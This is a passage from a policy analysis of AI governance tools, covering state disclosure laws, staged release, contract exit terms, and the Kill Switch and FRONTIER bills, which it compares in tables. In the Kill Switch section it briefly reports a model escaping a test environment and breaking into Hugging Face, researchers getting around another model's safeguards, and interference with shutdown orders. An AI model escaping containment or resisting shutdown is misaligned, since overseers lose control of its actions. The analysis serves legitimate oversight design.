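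Developers would probably sue. Several groups told NTIA that publishing weights is protected speech, while the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has argued that there is no general right to distribute them. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis of limits on dangerous AI, considers equal protection claims against release restrictions unlikely to succeed. It takes claims of procedural due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes something away, more seriously. This is another reason to make officials explain a refusal and to treat their silence as permission. Otherwise an agency that disliked a company could block its model indefinitely by never answering. The agency could still call an application incomplete and restart the review period, so the statute should allow that only once.

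### State laws as a backstop

States can still regulate when the federal government stops. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, more than 11 months after President Trump ended the federal reporting duty. It was the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law narrowed the gap in oversight for the developers it covers.

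New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The state's financial regulator will write and enforce the detailed rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois has passed a similar bill.

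Both laws mainly require disclosure. A state could learn from them that an open model was dangerous and still lack a clear power to block its release. States also change their minds, as Colorado did, and can do little about exported chips because export control is a federal power.

The federal government is trying to remove this backstop. On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes the Justice Department's move against Colorado as its first under that order. An executive order cannot annul a state law by itself, so the government needs a court or Congress to do that.

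A House draft from June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, by the same two sponsors, would stop states from imposing their own disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced, and lists that as the latest action. The September Senate draft would also override state laws.

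One national standard is easier for companies to follow than several state ones, but if Congress overrides the states and a later administration weakens the federal rules, no state rules remain as a backup. Congress could avoid this by overriding state laws only while the federal duty is in force. California's rules would then resume as soon as the federal ones lapsed, without a new vote by the state legislature.

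The FRONTIER Act's partial remedy, which deserves more attention, is to let state attorneys general enforce its reporting and audit duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Courts rarely make a federal agency enforce its own rules, so state enforcement would keep the duties effective under an administration that ignored them. It would not help if Congress repealed them.

### Staged release and tiered access

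A developer can design a release with regulatory gaps in mind even when no law requires it. In a staged release, it expands access gradually and monitors the results. Anthony Barrett, in a comment to NTIA, recommended that developers first offer a model in a controlled form and publish the weights only if no substantial harm appears over a sufficient period. This approach provides most of the benefit of waiting.

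OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019, from the smallest of four versions in February to the largest in November. By August, two computer scientists from Brown University had trained and released their own copy of the largest one. A staged release therefore delays access only while nobody else can build the same model. A hosted preview also reveals little about how the model behaves without its safeguards.

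Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. For most models, they think open publication may remain appropriate. The more dangerous ones would go through narrower channels:

- Under verified access, only researchers with checked credentials can download the weights. The UK Biobank, which holds health data on volunteers, already works in a similar way.
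- In a sandbox, researchers can run experiments on a model without ever holding its weights.
- Some models might never be safe enough to open at all, which would leave most of the world without them.

Özcan and colleagues would not withdraw models that are already public. They want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds, because companies currently set very different ones. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Soon afterwards DeepSeek updated its open R1 model, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so the comparison is rough, but DeepSeek did not need outside approval to release the update.

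Verified access still hands out copies of the weights, which is a serious weakness. In February 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody put the weights on BitTorrent. License terms do not help much. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the license forbade. A sandbox avoids this problem because the weights never leave the developer's servers, so a restored rule can still apply to them. However, a sandbox costs money to run, and a company under pressure to cut costs could close it.

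### Exit terms in contracts

The instrument that helps most with built-in systems is a contract. The Pentagon had no alternative ready when it had to remove Claude. A buyer can prepare for a change in the rules by writing these terms into the contract:

- The buyer can end the contract without a penalty if the law changes.
- The buyer owns its prompts, test cases and logs, and can move them in a format that other systems accept.
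- The supplier keeps the system running for a fixed period while the buyer switches.
- Once a year, the buyer runs the work on a second model, or with staff alone, and records how well it went.

The EU has turned some of this into law for cloud services. Its Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, normally gives a provider 30 days to move a departing customer, or up to seven months if 30 days is not technically feasible. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for switching. In the United States, the White House budget office told agencies in an April 2025 memo to protect themselves against dependence on one AI supplier. The memo exempts national security systems, where Claude was hardest to remove.

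The annual test matters most, because a right to leave is of little use to a buyer that has forgotten how to work without the system. Buyers are also most likely to skip this term, because the test takes staff time every year and helps only in an emergency. Suppliers will object to the other terms or charge for them. A government can also abuse these terms by using a change in the law as an excuse to drop a supplier that criticized it, so the contract should specify which changes count.

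For chips, the nearest equivalent is for an American company to rent out computing time instead of selling the hardware, so that a restored rule could still apply to the customer. The Gulf states and others would surely object, because they want to own their hardware.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on July 23, 2026, to make sure companies can switch off their most powerful models. They point to two events of that summer in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and the Commerce Department had used export law to shut down Anthropic's models. Lieu calls export law a blunt instrument that offers no option between doing nothing and a global shutdown.

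The text, US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers a company only if it meets three conditions:

1. It runs an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing at market prices, or a product that contains one.
2. It offers the system to others as a hosted service or through an API.
3. It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

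OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly qualify. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

Covered companies would have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days and keep the ability to stop the model, cut off all users or suspend particular accounts. In writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model down, disabling one ability, or moving customers to an earlier version or a backup system. Moving customers in this way resembles an exit term, and it would have made the June suspension less disruptive for anyone without a fallback.

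If the department found that a covered incident had occurred, it could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to tell its users and confirm that it had complied. It would also have to preserve the weights, so the order could be reversed.

The bill's definition of an incident is too wide in one respect and too narrow in another. It includes an unintended act by the AI that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage, and any interference with a lawful order to shut the AI down. It also includes any case in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if it does no harm, which read literally could cover a trivial malfunction. But incidents during structured testing do not count, so the bill probably would not have applied to either event that inspired it. Amazon's researchers found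 the way around Fable 5's safeguards by testing it. The GPT-5.6 Sol incident also started during a test, though a government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the model got out.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could then challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

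The bill would do almost nothing about weights that are already public. It does not cover a developer that publishes a model without hosting it. The department could order a cloud company to stop serving an open model if the company earned enough from it, but copies elsewhere would keep running. The department must consider how developers make weights available when it updates its definitions, so in theory it could add publishers. But publishers would then have to keep the ability to shut the model down, which none of them has, so the update would amount to a ban on publishing such models. A developer would have a good argument that Congress had not authorized a ban through a definition. If lawmakers want a ban, they should write it into the law explicitly.

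Lieu seems to have had hosted models in mind anyway. On August 6 he said that Congress had to pass the bill this year because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill had not become law by October 20, when Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, called it "dangerously unclear" who would use such switches and when. If Congress does not pass the bill by January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

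The Senate's rival version, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a switch in every advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it. Kennedy tried to speed it through on September 16. Senator Rand Paul blocked it, asking whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The House bill's thresholds mostly address Paul's objection. Neither bill addresses the argument in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that a switch-off order works only on a model that "lives in one place". Around the week of the June order, two Chinese companies released open-weight models with comparable abilities.

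The bill would mostly require developers of hosted models to keep their existing switches working. Attackers would try to take control of any switch, and a hospital or a power company could suffer if they succeeded, but hosted models already carry this risk. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner nevertheless claims that a mandatory switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

### Favoritism and the power to say no

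The more power officials have to stop a model, the more easily they can reward friends. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that this has already begun. OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials approved on July 8. The review is officially voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

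The think tank warns that because the rules are secret, the administration could give the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. It could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor that the president's family had invested in. Both cases are hypothetical, and the think tank cites no company that got an easier review because of its politics. It also accepts that the June action may have been legitimate. But a federal judge has found that the government punished Anthropic for criticizing it, and outsiders cannot check how a secret review treats each company.

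According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein makes the same complaint from a legal angle, that the government has enormous power over advanced models but no coherent framework for when to use it. Refusing to write a framework would not reduce that power, so the question is how to limit it. The two House bills do so in very different ways.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
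|---|---|---|
| What allows an order | An incident that has already happened | A present or impending risk of catastrophe, such as 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| How long it lasts | No limit | 45 days at first. A final order lasts 90 days, and the government can renew it only on a new finding |
| What the government must state | Nothing to the company. It reports to Congress | The basis, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them |
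| Who hears the first appeal | The department that issued it | An expedited hearing, where the government must justify the order |
| Maximum penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, and criminal liability if willful |

The FRONTIER Act would protect against favoritism much better than the Kill Switch Act. Under the Kill Switch Act, an order would last until the department or a court ended it. Courts can be slow, and the D.C. Circuit took more than six months to decide Anthropic's case against its Pentagon label, even after expediting it. The FRONTIER Act would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so they could not issue another improvised export order on that ground. They could still claim a different ground, and the June letter to Anthropic gave no reason.

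The FRONTIER Act has another advantage for published weights because it allows an order before anything has gone wrong, so officials could stop a release while the developer still held the only copy. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to be able to override such orders, and wants the same guardrails to apply to restrictions on open models under any law.

### When a rule is too hard to repeal

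A president can cancel in a day anything that rests on an executive order, so most of these instruments belong in statutes. But as computing gets cheaper, a threshold of 10^26 operations will cover models that nobody considers dangerous, and a statute that Congress cannot easily change would slow them all down. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by letting an official raise its thresholds, though a hostile administration could raise them until the act covered nobody. A statute could cap each increase, for example at a factor of three a year.

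Automatic expiry dates, the usual answer to outdated rules, are a poor fit here because they open a gap if Congress doesn't act in time. A safer approach is to require a regular public review and leave the rule in force until legislators decide otherwise.

Only the duty to test before an irreversible release justifies making repeal difficult, and it is also one of the least burdensome duties to keep. If a duty on hosted models or hiring software turns out to be a mistake, legislators should be able to drop it, because a later government can restore it and still reach most of what companies deployed in between. Some conditions, such as allowing repeal only alongside a replacement, would be excessive for a whole AI law but are reasonable for a 30-day notice that affects a few developers a year.

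The table below gives a judgment on how well each instrument suits the four kinds of deployment.

| Instrument | Published weights | Hosted model | Built-in system | Exported chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal tied to a replacement | Strong, if the old rule covered publication | Useful | Useful, but wasteful if the two rules differ a lot | Strong |
| Liability kept during a suspension | Deters a release, but cannot undo it | Useful | Strong: companies keep testing and keep records | Deters a sale, but cannot undo it |
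| Exemption with an end date | Almost none | Useful | Strong, if legislators do not move the date | Little |
| Notice and testing before release | Strong: probably the best single instrument | Less necessary, since the developer can withdraw the model | Useful for the riskiest uses | Useful for very large shipments |
| State laws | Disclosure only | Disclosure and incident reports | Useful, for instance for rights to an explanation | None |
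| Staged release and tiered access | Useful until the first full copy leaves the developer's control | Useful | Useful: one site at a time | Useful: licenses in small batches |
| Shutdown capability | None over other people's copies | Strong | Useful only with a tested fallback | Works where an American company runs the chips |
| Exit terms in contracts | None | Useful for customers | Strong, if the buyer tests them | Renting instead of selling |
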